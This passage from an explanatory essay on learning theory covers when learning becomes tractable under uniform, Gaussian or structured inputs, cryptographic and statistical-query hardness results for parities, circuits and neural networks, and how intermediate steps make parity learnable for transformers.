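Li and colleagues also found theoretical support. Proofs that a formula has no short resolution proof often rely on *expanders*, graphs that can't be divided into large parts without cutting many connections. They showed that keeping certain measures of the hierarchy small limits how large an expander the formula's graph can contain. This removes some known sources of difficulty but doesn't prove that solvers will be fast.

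In their assessment, no measure proposed by 2021 both predicted solving times well and came with a guarantee for a large share of industrial formulas. They consider this gap one of the central problems of the field. A guarantee would have to show both that a short proof exists and that the solver can find it. In the talk *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving*, Atserias goes through a proof that searching for resolution proofs is itself NP-hard. *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks* studies the search by running solvers on formulas known to have short proofs and observing which ways of choosing guesses find them.

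### What carries over to learning

Experience with SAT supports Guerzhoy's point more strongly than 2-SAT does. For 2-SAT, there is a proof that the restricted problem is easy. But engineers were solving huge industrial SAT formulas long before anyone could explain why, and without a proof that their methods would work. So the lack of a proof that human data is tractable is only a weak reason to think it is intractable.

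Strictly speaking, no single formula is intractable, because a program can simply print the right answer, just as a hard-coded learner can succeed on a fixed distribution. Complexity theory therefore needs a family of formulas of growing size. According to Li and colleagues, nobody has a suitable mathematical definition of the formulas that occur in practice, and Guerzhoy says the same about the distribution of human behaviour.

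But critics of the Ingenia theorem can't show that human data is easy to learn from just by pointing out that it is highly structured. The cryptographic formulas are as structured as any from industry, and they are hard. Whether structure helps depends on what it is and whether the available methods can use it. SAT researchers mostly learned which structures helped by running the solvers, and several of their explanations for the results later failed.

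The comparison between SAT solvers and learners is limited because they get different information. A solver gets the whole formula, which always contains enough information to determine the answer. It can also look for symmetries among all the clauses and simplify them before it starts to search. A learner gets only samples, which may not contain enough information even for a learner with unlimited time.

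Some learning problems can nevertheless be written as SAT problems. Iser and Schreiber describe how to encode the search for a small *decision tree*, a series of questions about an input that leads to a label. The formula has a solution exactly when some tree of the chosen depth labels all the samples correctly. A formula built from human data might well be easier to solve than one built from Hirahara's secret shares. However, Iser and Schreiber report that this approach is slow or infeasible for large data sets. It works better to build a tree with heuristics first and then use a solver to improve small parts of it. Solvers that are fast on circuits are evidently not always fast on learning problems, even when those problems are written as formulas.

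A solver's answers can also be checked. If it finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can verify it by substituting it into the formula. If it reports that none exists, it can supply a proof. In the 2025 competition, a separate program had up to 45,000 seconds to check such a proof, and the formula counted as unsolved if the time ran out. A method with no guarantee of speed can therefore still give answers that are certain. When it fails, it usually runs out of time, and the user knows that the formula is still unsolved.

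A learner's program can be wrong without any sign of it, and testing it on fresh samples gives only a statistical estimate of its error rate. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, an engineer would need about three million test cases with no mistakes. That may be good enough for AI-by-Learning, but it gives little information about rare situations.

Finally, some of the success of SAT solvers on industrial formulas comes from selection. Iser and Schreiber recommend SAT for some kinds of task and not others. For planning the routes of many robots at once, for example, solvers do best on small, crowded maps, and direct search does best on large maps with few constraints. They also describe how solver designers and users adapt to each other. Engineers who find that a formula takes too long can encode the problem differently or try another method. Engineers who train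 a learner on human behaviour can also choose which tasks to attempt and how to represent the data, but they can't choose how people behave.

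## What becomes easier to learn when the inputs follow a known distribution?

Nobody has a mathematical definition of the formulas that engineers give to SAT solvers, which makes it hard to prove theorems about them. Learning theorists often avoid the same difficulty by picking an input distribution that is easy to define, usually uniform bits, where all strings are equally likely, or standard Gaussian inputs, which are lists of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve. Neither looks much like human data, but on these inputs some concept classes can be learned efficiently even though they are hard to learn when the learner must succeed on every distribution.

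### Halfspaces with some wrong labels

A *halfspace* is a rule that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results, and answers +1 if the total reaches a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. A bank that scores loan applicants by points uses such a rule. If the labels follow a halfspace exactly, learning is easy on every distribution. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that each example is then a linear inequality the unknown weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time.

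Labels from real sources rarely follow a simple rule exactly. In *agnostic learning*, the labels can be anything, and the learner only has to come close to the best rule in the class. For halfspaces, the program it outputs must have error at most opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best halfspace. It is as if an adversary had looked at the data and changed a fraction opt of the best halfspace's labels.

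*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) gives strong evidence that learning halfspaces is hard when no halfspace fits the data perfectly and the learner must work on every distribution. Under the paper's complexity assumption, no efficient learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 50% on every distribution where some halfspace labels 99% of cases correctly. This holds even if the learner may output a classifier that isn't a halfspace.

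The assumption is about lists of equations, each stating whether an odd or an even number of certain variables are true. If one assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination finds it. Daniely assumes that a few wrong equations make the problem hard, so that no fast method can distinguish a list in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from a random list, where even the best assignment satisfies only about half. Daniely turns these lists into labelled examples. A random list gives random labels, while a nearly satisfiable list gives labels that some halfspace nearly fits. A learner that beat chance whenever a good halfspace existed could therefore distinguish the two kinds of list.

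Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached the same conclusion by assuming that finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids is hard in the worst case. Cryptographers base encryption schemes on that assumption.

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues proved in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2006) that a learner can reach error opt + ε in polynomial time, for any fixed ε, if the inputs are uniform bits or points spread evenly over a sphere. The same holds for any *log-concave* distribution, a family that includes all Gaussians. The labels may still be as adversarial as before.

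An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε can still be too slow to use. The best known bound for uniform or Gaussian inputs is about n^(1/ε²) steps for n features, ignoring a constant in the exponent. With 100 features and ε at 10%, that is 10^200 steps. Tiegel's paper and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) give evidence that no method can do much better.

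The problem becomes far easier if the learner's error may exceed opt by a small factor. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) cites another result of Daniely's, an algorithm for Gaussian inputs with an error of at most (1 + μ) × opt + ε. For any constant μ above zero, it runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. If the best halfspace is wrong in 1% of cases and μ is 0.1, the error is at most 1.1% plus ε. Without the assumption about the inputs, no efficient learner can guarantee an error much below 50%.

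### The low-degree method

The learners for uniform inputs mostly descend from a method that Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, introduced. It is convenient to write both bits and labels as +1 and −1. The *parity* of a set of bits is then their product. Every target function is a weighted sum of parities, and there is only one way to write it as such a sum. For example, the majority of three bits a, b and c is

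(a + b + c)/2 − abc/2.

If a and b are +1 and c is −1, this gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, as it should. The weights are called *Fourier coefficients*, and their squares always add up to 1. The coefficient of a parity is the average, over all strings, of the target's label times that parity. The method uses this to estimate coefficients from examples:

1. Choose a degree d and list every set of at most d bits.
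2. For each set, multiply the label of each example by the parity of the set, and average the results. This is the estimated coefficient.
3. Multiply each parity by its estimated coefficient and add them all up.
4. Output a program that computes this sum for a new input and answers with its sign.

For 100 bits and degree 3, there are 166,751 sets of at most 3 bits. The program's error is at most the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients, plus a small sampling error. So the method succeeds when nearly all of the target's weight is on small sets. It fails completely for the parity of all n bits, where the coefficient of the full set is 1 and all the others are 0.

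Linial and colleagues proved that the weight is on small sets for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. The resulting learner takes *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning the exponent of n grows like a power of log n. This is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. Servedio reported in 2025 that nobody had found a method substantially faster than 2^n for arbitrary distributions, even for circuits with three layers.

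### A vote among 21 bits

Suppose that the inputs are 100 uniform bits and the label is the majority vote of 21 of them. The learner doesn't know which 21. The coefficient of a voting bit is the probability that the other 20 votes are tied, because only then does the bit affect the result:

184,756 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.176.

The coefficient of each of the other 79 bits is 0. With 2,500 examples, the chance is better than 99% that the estimates for all the voting bits are above 0.088 and those for all the others are below it. The learner can then keep the 21 bits with large estimates and output their majority, which is the target. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses this gap between the coefficients to prove that majority functions are exactly learnable under uniform inputs.

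The general error bound is much weaker here. The squares of the 21 coefficients add up to only 0.65, so the error bound at degree 1 is 35%. Including all sets of three bits lowers it only to 23%. But the degree-1 sum already has the right sign on every input if its coefficients are exact.

### What correlations do to it

Step 2 relies on the inputs being uniform. The product of two different parities then averages to zero, so the learner can measure each coefficient without interference from the others. Furst, Jackson and Smith extended the method in 1991 to bits that are biased but still independent, but correlated bits are harder to handle.

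To see why, suppose a coin flip sets a hidden "mood" for each input, either +1 or −1, and each of the 100 bits matches the mood with probability 60%. The label is still the majority of the same 21 bits. Non-voting bits are now correlated with the label, because both depend on the mood. The average of the label times the bit is about 0.243 for voting bits and 0.130 for the others, so all 100 bits are above the old cut-off of 0.088. If the learner uses these averages as its coefficients, the 79 non-voting bits get more total weight than the 21 voting bits, and the program is wrong on about 16% of inputs.

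Estimating all the coefficients together, instead of one at a time, takes the correlations into account. *Polynomial regression* does this by finding the polynomial of degree d that best fits the labels. Kalai and colleagues point out that the low-degree method is a special case of it under uniform inputs. In the mood example, with enough data, degree-1 regression gives the voting bits a weight of 0.124 and the others 0.006. The error falls to about 3%, and dropping the tiny weights leaves exactly the right vote.

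When some labels are wrong, the error bound depends on how the regression measures fit. Kalai and colleagues can bound the error only by 8 × opt + ε if the regression minimises the squared difference between polynomial and label, but by opt + ε if it minimises the absolute difference.

Polynomial regression can be run on any data, but these bounds require some low-degree polynomial to be close to the target on most inputs. A polynomial changes gradually and can't match a halfspace's jump from −1 to +1, so the two differ most near the halfspace's boundary. Only 0.8% of standard Gaussian inputs are within 0.01 of a boundary through the centre. An arbitrary distribution can put nearly all of its inputs that close to the boundary, and then there may be no accurate low-degree approximation.

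### DNF formulas and small neural networks

A *DNF formula* is an OR of AND rules, called terms. According to Servedio, the fastest known learner that works on every distribution takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3) × log s) time for formulas with s terms on n variables. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz gave evidence that no such learner runs in polynomial time, assuming that random SAT formulas are hard to refute.

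When inputs are uniformly distributed, a learner can ignore a formula's long terms because they are rarely true. A term with 17 conditions is true for only one string in 131,072, so even if a formula has 1,000 terms, those with 17 or more conditions together affect less than 1% of strings. In general, to learn a formula with s terms over n variables to within error ε, the learner needs to consider only terms with up to about log(s/ε) conditions, which takes time of about n^(log(s/ε)). Under an arbitrary distribution, the strings that make a long term true may be common, so the learner cannot safely ignore that term.

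A neural network with one hidden layer of m simple threshold units computes some function of m halfspaces. If the function is AND, the network accepts only inputs that lie in all m halfspaces. Tiegel cites a proof that distribution-free learning of such ANDs is hard, even with correct labels, if certain lattice-based encryption schemes are secure. That proof needs many halfspaces, but even for ANDs of two halfspaces, Servedio reports that theorists have made progress only when the weights are small whole numbers.

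*Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known running times for uniform inputs. The table below combines them with the results above. It leaves out constants and slowly growing factors in the exponents, and "hard" always means hard under an unproven assumption.

| Target functions | Every distribution | Uniform bits |
|---|---|---|
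| Halfspaces, correct labels | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Halfspaces, some wrong labels | Hard even to beat chance | n^(1/ε²) |
| DNF formulas with s terms | 2^(n^(1/3) × log s) | n^(log(s/ε)) |
| ANDs of m halfspaces | Hard for large m | n^(log(m+1)/ε²) |
| Any function of m halfspaces | Hard for large m | n^(m²/ε²) |
| Circuits with a fixed number of layers, at least three | Nothing much faster than 2^n known | n^(a power of log(n/ε)) |

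For a network with ten hidden units and an ε of 10%, the exponent in the fifth row is about 10,000. Such networks are tractable in theory, but the theory doesn't provide a usable way to train them.

### Weakly correlated inputs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also extended nearly all of these results to many *Ising models*, which physicists introduced to describe magnets. In an Ising model, each pair of bits has a strength with which the two tend to agree or disagree. The extension covers models at "high temperature", where these influences are weak enough that, if the bits are redrawn one at a time, their values soon barely depend on where they started. Polynomial regression then takes about as long as under uniform inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that the central insight came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which they asked in autumn 2026 to extend their earlier work. Feng, Yang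 and colleagues (2026), in *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models*, gave a quasi-polynomial learner for circuits with a fixed number of layers under a related family of distributions.

The hidden-mood example doesn't satisfy the condition when there are many bits, because a process that redraws one bit at a time would almost never get from a string of mostly +1s to one of mostly −1s. The topic of a document or the lighting in a photograph may similarly affect many features at once, so it is doubtful that human data satisfies the condition. Learning can still succeed without it, as regression worked well in the hidden-mood example.

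### Competing only with robust rules

*Smoothed analysis* puts most of the restriction somewhere else. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, require only that extreme inputs are rare. In return, the learner no longer has to match the best rule in the class, only the best rule that still works after a small random shift of the input. For a rule f, the error that counts is

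Pr[f(x + σz) ≠ y],

where x is the input, y its label, z standard Gaussian noise and σ the size of the shift. The learner's error may exceed the smallest such value by at most ε.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and a halfspace labels every input correctly. If all the inputs are 0.3 away from the boundary, the shift changes the answer in about 0.1% of cases, so the learner has to do almost as well as the halfspace. If they are all only 0.01 away, the shift changes the answer in 46% of cases, and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Hardness proofs can use rules whose answers change this easily, and under the new definition the learner doesn't have to match them. A single halfspace can then be learned in about the same time as with Gaussian inputs, even on discrete distributions that appear in hardness proofs. The method extends to any rule that depends on only a few directions in the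 input space and has a reasonably simple boundary, but the running time can grow quickly with the number of directions.

How much is lost by only requiring a learner to match robust rules depends on the task. A rule for recognising objects should be robust, because a slight change in the brightness of the pixels rarely affects what a photograph shows. In arithmetic, changing one digit of the question changes the answer, so a learner held to this requirement might be allowed to do badly.

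### Checking the assumption

An engineer who uses a learner designed for Gaussian inputs wants to know whether its guarantee applies. When labels may be wrong, they can't find out by testing the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program has an error of 30%, the best halfspace might be no better, or it might have an error of 1%.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore pair the learner with a tester that checks the data first. If the inputs are Gaussian, the tester must be likely to accept. Whatever the input distribution, the chance that the tester accepts and the learner then misses its guarantee must be small.

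No finite number of examples is enough for the tester to confirm, in the strict sense, that the distribution is Gaussian. Even for 100 uniform bits, a full check to within 10% would take around 10^17 examples. But the learner doesn't need the inputs to be exactly Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that for halfspaces, the averages of products of a few coordinates only need to be close to their Gaussian values, and a tester can estimate those averages. The tester and learner together take about n^(1/ε⁴) time, which later work reduced to n^(1/ε²), roughly the time for learning alone.

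A similar test for uniform bits would quickly detect the hidden mood. The sum of 100 uniform bits has a variance of 100, and the mood raises it to 496.

Testing is not always this fast. A function is *monotone* if switching a bit from −1 to +1 never turns a positive label negative. Learning monotone functions from n uniform bits with some wrong labels takes about 2^(√n/ε²) time, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any combination of tester and learner needs time exponential in n. Human data would presumably fail a test for uniform or Gaussian inputs, and the engineer would then know only that this guarantee doesn't apply, not whether the data is learnable.

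### Splitting the inputs into simple pieces

Some complicated distributions consist of a few simple ones. In the mood example, suppose the mood is one of the input bits. Asking whether that bit is +1 splits the inputs into two groups, and within each group the other bits are independent. More generally, a decision tree that asks up to d questions may split a distribution into as many as 2^d simple pieces. The uniform distribution needs no questions, and n questions are enough for any distribution over n input bits.

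*Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (2023) shows how to turn any learner for uniform inputs into one that handles such distributions. The method first finds the tree, then runs the original learner on each piece. But to find the tree, it has to request inputs that meet conditions it chooses, including very rare inputs, while ordinary learners only receive random examples.

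Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, proved that random examples alone can't efficiently reveal the tree, and gave a method that doesn't need it. For every choice of d bits and every way of setting them, the method runs the original learner on the examples that match. It then chooses the tree whose combined programs make the fewest mistakes on fresh examples. This may not be the tree that describes the distribution, but its predictions are about as good. Unlike the 2023 method, this one can use a learner for independent biased bits, which the mood example requires.

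The method needs more computation as d grows. With 100 bits, it runs the original learner 200 times for d = 1, about 1.3 million times for d = 3 and about 2 × 10^16 times for d = 10. If the mood is hidden, as it was originally, no short series of questions about the visible bits separates the two groups, so the method doesn't help.

Blanc and colleagues suggest that learning time may depend on the complexity of the distribution as well as that of the target function. They ask whether the known distribution-free hardness results could be shown to hold for distributions that are "complicated" in some formal sense. With an answer, researchers could ask whether human data is complicated in that sense too. Blanc and colleagues' work on samplable distributions also considers cases between one known distribution and all distributions, but it starts from all distributions.

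### Are uniform inputs any more realistic?

A defender of the Ingenia theorem could object that critics have replaced an unrealistically hard distribution with an unrealistically easy one. People in the field largely agree that the easy distributions are unrealistic. Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, for example, write that learning under uniform or Gaussian inputs is "rarely practically motivated". A guarantee for uniform bits does not apply to human data, so none of these theorems shows that human behaviour is tractable to learn from.

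These results still strengthen the case against inferring that human data is hard to learn from because arbitrary data is. The earlier counterexample, sorting images by brightness, had a trivial target. But learning halfspaces goes from intractable to tractable when the inputs change, even though the concept class and the proportion of wrong labels stay the same. So a concept class can be provably hard to learn only because of unusual inputs. Results for uniform bits don't show whether human inputs are unusual in that way.

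The low-degree method requires only that a low-degree polynomial comes close to the target on the inputs that occur. This condition could also hold on distributions for which theorists haven't proved it, and one could look for such a polynomial in data from people. But this probably doesn't explain the success of neural networks. In 2012 a network learned to classify photographs of 1.2 million bits, and even a polynomial of degree 2 on inputs of that size has about 700 billion coefficients.

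## What stays hard to learn even when the inputs are simple?

Suppose again that the inputs are 100 uniform bits, written as +1 and −1, and that the label depends on 21 of them, but the learner doesn't know which. If the label is their majority vote, 2,500 examples are enough to find all 21, because each one agrees with the label more often than not. If the label is instead their parity, the product of the 21 bits, the inputs are the same and the rule is just as short, but each bit agrees with the label exactly half the time. The product of any 20 of them does too, because the remaining bit is as likely to flip that product as to leave it unchanged, so a learner that has found 20 of the bits still predicts no better than chance.

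### Learning from averages

Under uniform inputs, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the accuracy of a wrong guess doesn't show how close it is. Michael Kearns's *statistical-query* model, from the 1990s, lets theorists prove that a whole type of learner fails for this reason. The learner chooses a function g with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of g(x) × y over all inputs x and their labels y, but sees no individual examples. The average it receives may be off by up to τ. (With two possible labels, any other question about averages splits into one of this kind and one whose answer doesn't depend on the target.) An average over a million examples typically has an error of about 1/1,000, so that is a realistic value for τ.

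Let c(S) be the exact answer to a query if the hidden set of bits is S. The numbers c(S) are the Fourier coefficients of g, so over all possible sets

Σ c(S)² ≤ 1.

So c(S) is above τ or below −τ for at most 1/τ² sets. For every other set, 0 is an acceptable answer, so a learner that receives 0 can rule out at most 1/τ² sets.

There are about 2 × 10^21 ways to choose 21 bits out of 100. If τ is 1/1,000, each answer of 0 rules out at most a million of them, so the learner may need about 2 × 10^15 queries. This argument does not depend on whether P equals NP.

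With only three relevant bits, there are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 candidates, and a computer can quickly test them all. For k relevant bits out of n, the number of candidates grows roughly like n^k when k is small. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) cites the general result that, for k up to n/2, an efficient statistical-query learner exists if and only if k stays constant as n grows.

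The result matters for neural networks because a gradient, the quantity that tells training how to adjust the weights, is usually an average over examples. The only part of it that depends on the target is an average of the label times something else. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that training with slightly inaccurate gradients can't learn a random parity in a polynomial number of steps if the number of relevant bits is proportional to n. The inaccuracies can be exponentially small, but the proof lets an adversary choose them. The proof also covers only averaged gradients. A network that trains on one example at a time can in principle learn parities, because Abbe and Sandon's specially designed starting weights let it imitate any efficient algorithm.

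### Gaussian elimination and wrong labels

Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently by treating each example as an equation, as it did with Hirahara's secret shares. With 100 bits and 110 examples, the equations determine the hidden set with probability above 99.9%. So noiseless parity is easy for learners that can combine individual examples, though it is hard for learners that use averages.

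Wrong labels take this advantage away. Elimination adds equations together, and the errors add up too. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. By the time elimination has isolated one unknown among 100, the resulting equation is typically a sum of about 50 of the original ones. The probability that it is correct is

1/2 + 0.8^50 / 2 ≈ 50.0007%.

A learner could instead pick 100 examples at random, and repeat this until all their labels are right. That takes about 38,000 attempts on average, which is feasible. With 1,000 bits, the learner needs 1,000 correctly labeled examples, which takes about 6 × 10^45 attempts.

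For noise rates that don't shrink with n, the best method for learning noisy parity that *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) cites takes about 2^(n/log n) steps. Theorists widely conjecture that the problem is hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong, and cryptographers have relied on versions of this conjecture since the early 1990s. But according to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), the known reductions from worst-case problems don't rule out a quasi-polynomial method at the noise levels that cryptographers use. Recent AI results don't seem to include such a method, since *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's theorems in this area as of 7 October, lists no title on noisy parity.

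Noise does little harm when few bits are relevant. With three relevant bits out of 100, the learner can still try all 161,700 candidates. The right one agrees with about 90% of the labels and each wrong one with about half, so 200 examples are enough to identify the right one with more than 99% confidence.

### Shallow circuits

Cryptography also provides targets that are hard to learn even when every label is correct, unlike in noisy parity. Michael Kharitonov proved in 1993 that circuits with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn from uniformly random input bits if that number is large enough. His proof assumes that factoring certain products of two primes takes time 2^(n^c) for n-bit numbers and some constant c above zero.

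The proof relies on hiding a pseudorandom function inside the circuit. A shallow circuit can't compute one that uses all n input bits, but it can compute a smaller one that uses only a power of log n of them. The smaller function is quicker to break, so the theorem rules out learning in polynomial time but not in quasi-polynomial time. The low-degree method, which learns these circuits in quasi-polynomial time, is therefore close to the best possible. The hardness result holds even if the learner can choose its own inputs.

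Kharitonov's assumption has survived so far. In 2026, AI helped people factor two well-known challenge numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, but Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* attributes this to brute force rather than a weakness in the mathematics.

### Small networks with Gaussian inputs

Replacing bits with numbers that vary smoothly, as those in photographs and sounds do, doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. The signs of Gaussian inputs are uniform bits, so a hard function of bits gives a hard function of Gaussian inputs. But a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged, can't reproduce the sign's jump at zero.

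Daniely and Vardi (2021) found a way around this in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*. Their network pushes its output down to 0 whenever any input is very close to zero. If "very close" means within 0.001, this affects about 8% of examples with 100 inputs. Anyone can then convert an example made of bits into one made of Gaussian numbers by replacing each bit with a random Gaussian number of the same sign, keeping the label if none of the numbers is too close to zero and lowering it otherwise. A learner for these networks would therefore also learn the original function of bits.

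The conversion adds layers to the network. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that one extra layer is enough for functions such as parity. They used parities to prove, without relying on unproven assumptions, that no efficient statistical-query learner can learn all networks with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs. This rules out most of the methods for which theorists had proved guarantees.

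To rule out every efficient learner, Chen and colleagues started from a problem called Learning with Rounding. The secret is a list of whole numbers, and each input is another such list. To get the label, one multiplies the matching entries, adds the products, takes the remainder after division by, say, 1,000, and keeps only the first of its three digits. The input and the secret fully determine the label, so there is no noise, but the missing digits disrupt elimination much as noise would.

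Evidence that this problem is hard comes from lattice cryptography, where Anthropic recently posted faster quantum algorithms. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms apply to lattices with a special algebraic structure and extremely large dimensions. The version of Learning with Rounding that Chen and colleagues use doesn't have that structure.

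Learning can also stay hard when the inputs have few degrees of freedom. Researchers often suppose that natural data is like this, even if each input consists of many numbers. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes inputs that all lie on a single curve, so one number specifies each input. The curve passes through a separate region for every possible bit string, and under a cryptographic assumption, networks with one hidden layer are still hard to learn on it.

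### Restricting the target or the inputs

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, gave evidence that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved target is enough on its own to make learning easy.

For well-behaved inputs, Shamir considered targets that apply a wave to a weighted sum of the inputs, such as cos(2π w·x), where w is the list of weights. Parity is similar because it also switches back and forth as a sum increases. With Gaussian inputs, the error of a guess as a function of its weights has only two minima, at the right weights and at their mirror image. Training can't get stuck at a wrong minimum, but it has almost no slope to follow. At a distance of 1 from the right weights, the error is only about three billionths below its value on the surrounding plateau. Shamir proved that the gradient is almost the same for nearly every direction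 of w, whatever network one is training.

This rules out only gradient methods. Chen and colleagues note that some problems of this type can be solved by lattice methods, which combine individual examples as Gaussian elimination does. As with parity, a little noise makes the problem harder. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under a lattice-type hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn all networks with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs when the labels contain small random errors.

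Shamir studied well-behaved targets by fixing a single small network and letting the inputs vary. He points out that a learner could output a fixed target without using the data, so he considered only learners that treat the data in the same way after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Gradient descent does this if one first rescales the data to a standard shape. For such a learner, a change of coordinates can make any other network of the same size look like the fixed one. If it could learn the fixed network on every input distribution, it could learn every network of that size on every distribution, which is hard if random SAT formulas are hard to refute.

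Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, extended this to all efficient learners by drawing the weights at random. They proved that for several natural ways of drawing the weights, most networks are hard to learn, so the hardness isn't limited to networks with contrived weights. But in their result an adversary chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights. When the input distribution can't depend on the weights, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) gives a polynomial-time method that learns random networks of fixed depth to within any fixed error, for any distribution of inputs on a sphere.

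| What is fixed | What varies | Learners ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bits | Parity of an unknown set | Statistical-query | None |
| Uniform bits, some wrong labels | Parity of an unknown set | All efficient | Noisy parity is hard |
| Uniform bits | Circuits with a fixed number of layers | All efficient | Factoring takes time 2^(n^c) |
| Gaussian inputs | Direction of a wave | Gradient-based | None |
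| Gaussian inputs | Networks with two hidden layers | Statistical-query | None |
| Gaussian inputs | Networks with two hidden layers | All efficient | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| One small network | Input distribution | Those unaffected by linear changes of coordinates | Random SAT formulas are hard to refute |
| How the weights are drawn | Input distribution, which may depend on the weights | All efficient | Random constraint problems are hard to refute |

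None of these results relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a popular assumption about how long solving SAT must take. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI both posted refutations of the hypothesis in October 2026. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed a month later.

Learning may stay hard even when both the inputs and the function being learned are restricted. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) shows that depth-three networks remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs after small random changes to their weights, assuming that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists. Whether restrictions make learning easier depends on which ones are combined, and two kinds of structure help a great deal when neural networks are trained by gradient descent.

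### Targets with easy first steps

A lone parity gives the learner nothing to start from. Abbe and colleagues added simpler terms that lead up to it. Their *staircase function* is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k,

where the learner doesn't know which of the n bits play the roles of x₁, x₂ and so on.

For n = 30 and k = 10, there are about 30 million candidates for the last term. But the first term is a single bit, so the learner can find it by testing 30 candidates. Once it has x₁, it can find x₂ by testing the product of x₁ with each of the other 29 bits. Ten such steps take 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 tests. Using these values of n and k, Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on the staircase and on its last term alone. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but it learned nothing when trained on the last term alone.

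They also proved a general theorem about functions with the *staircase property*. In such a function, for every product of two or more bits that appears, at least one of the products made by removing a single bit also appears, and no coefficient is too large or too small. A suitable network learns any such function in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and the limit on the coefficients. The theorem covers a network trained one layer at a time, which is unusual in practice, but the experiment used ordinary training.

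Missing steps make learning harder. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the learner has to find three new inputs at once, which theorists call a *leap* of 3. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reports that for one family of such functions, simple gradient methods succeed with on the order of n^(l−1) examples, where n is the number of inputs and l is the largest leap. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for 100 inputs and a leap of 3, and 10^18 for a leap of 10. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn some staircases that lack their lower steps, even though a statistical-query learner can start from the product of all n bits and work downwards.

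### Examples that show the working

The simpler pieces don't have to be part of the target if the training data contains them. Suppose the label is the parity of 64 unknown bits out of 100, and each example also lists 63 intermediate results. The first 32 are parities of two relevant bits each, the next 16 are parities of two of those, and so on up to the label. For each result, the learner only has to find the right pair among the values that come before it, and there are at most 13,041 pairs to test. Finding all 63 pairs takes fewer than 822,000 tests, and 30 examples are enough to reject the wrong pairs with high probability. Without the intermediate results, the learner would have to find the right set of 64 bits among about 2 × 10^27 candidates.

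Kim and Suzuki proved that gradient descent can use such data. They studied a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their version writes out intermediate results one at a time. If it receives the correct earlier results at each step of training, one weight update is enough to learn any parity whose number of relevant bits is a power of two. If it has to rely on its own earlier results, it needs somewhat more updates and extra data to check that the steps are sound.

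Experiments show a similar contrast. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on final answers reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit parities and 50% on longer ones. Those trained on written steps reached 100% at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but fell to about 50% when the experimenters erased the steps before the answer. Writing a meaningless symbol in place of each step was no better than answering at once, so the gain did not come from the extra space for computation.

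A model can also learn from steps and later do without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves this for a one-layer transformer, which first learns a hidden parity from examples that show every step. Training then removes the steps a few at a time, until the model gives the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar theorem for deeper transformers, where the number of relevant bits is proportional to n. In both cases, gradient descent could not have found the final program from questions and answers alone. The inputs and the target are the same either way, so all of the difference comes from the steps included in the training examples.

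Training on easier problems first can replace written steps. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model learns the parity of one bit, then of two, then of three. Each stage builds on an internal result from the previous one, and no one has to specify what that result should look like.

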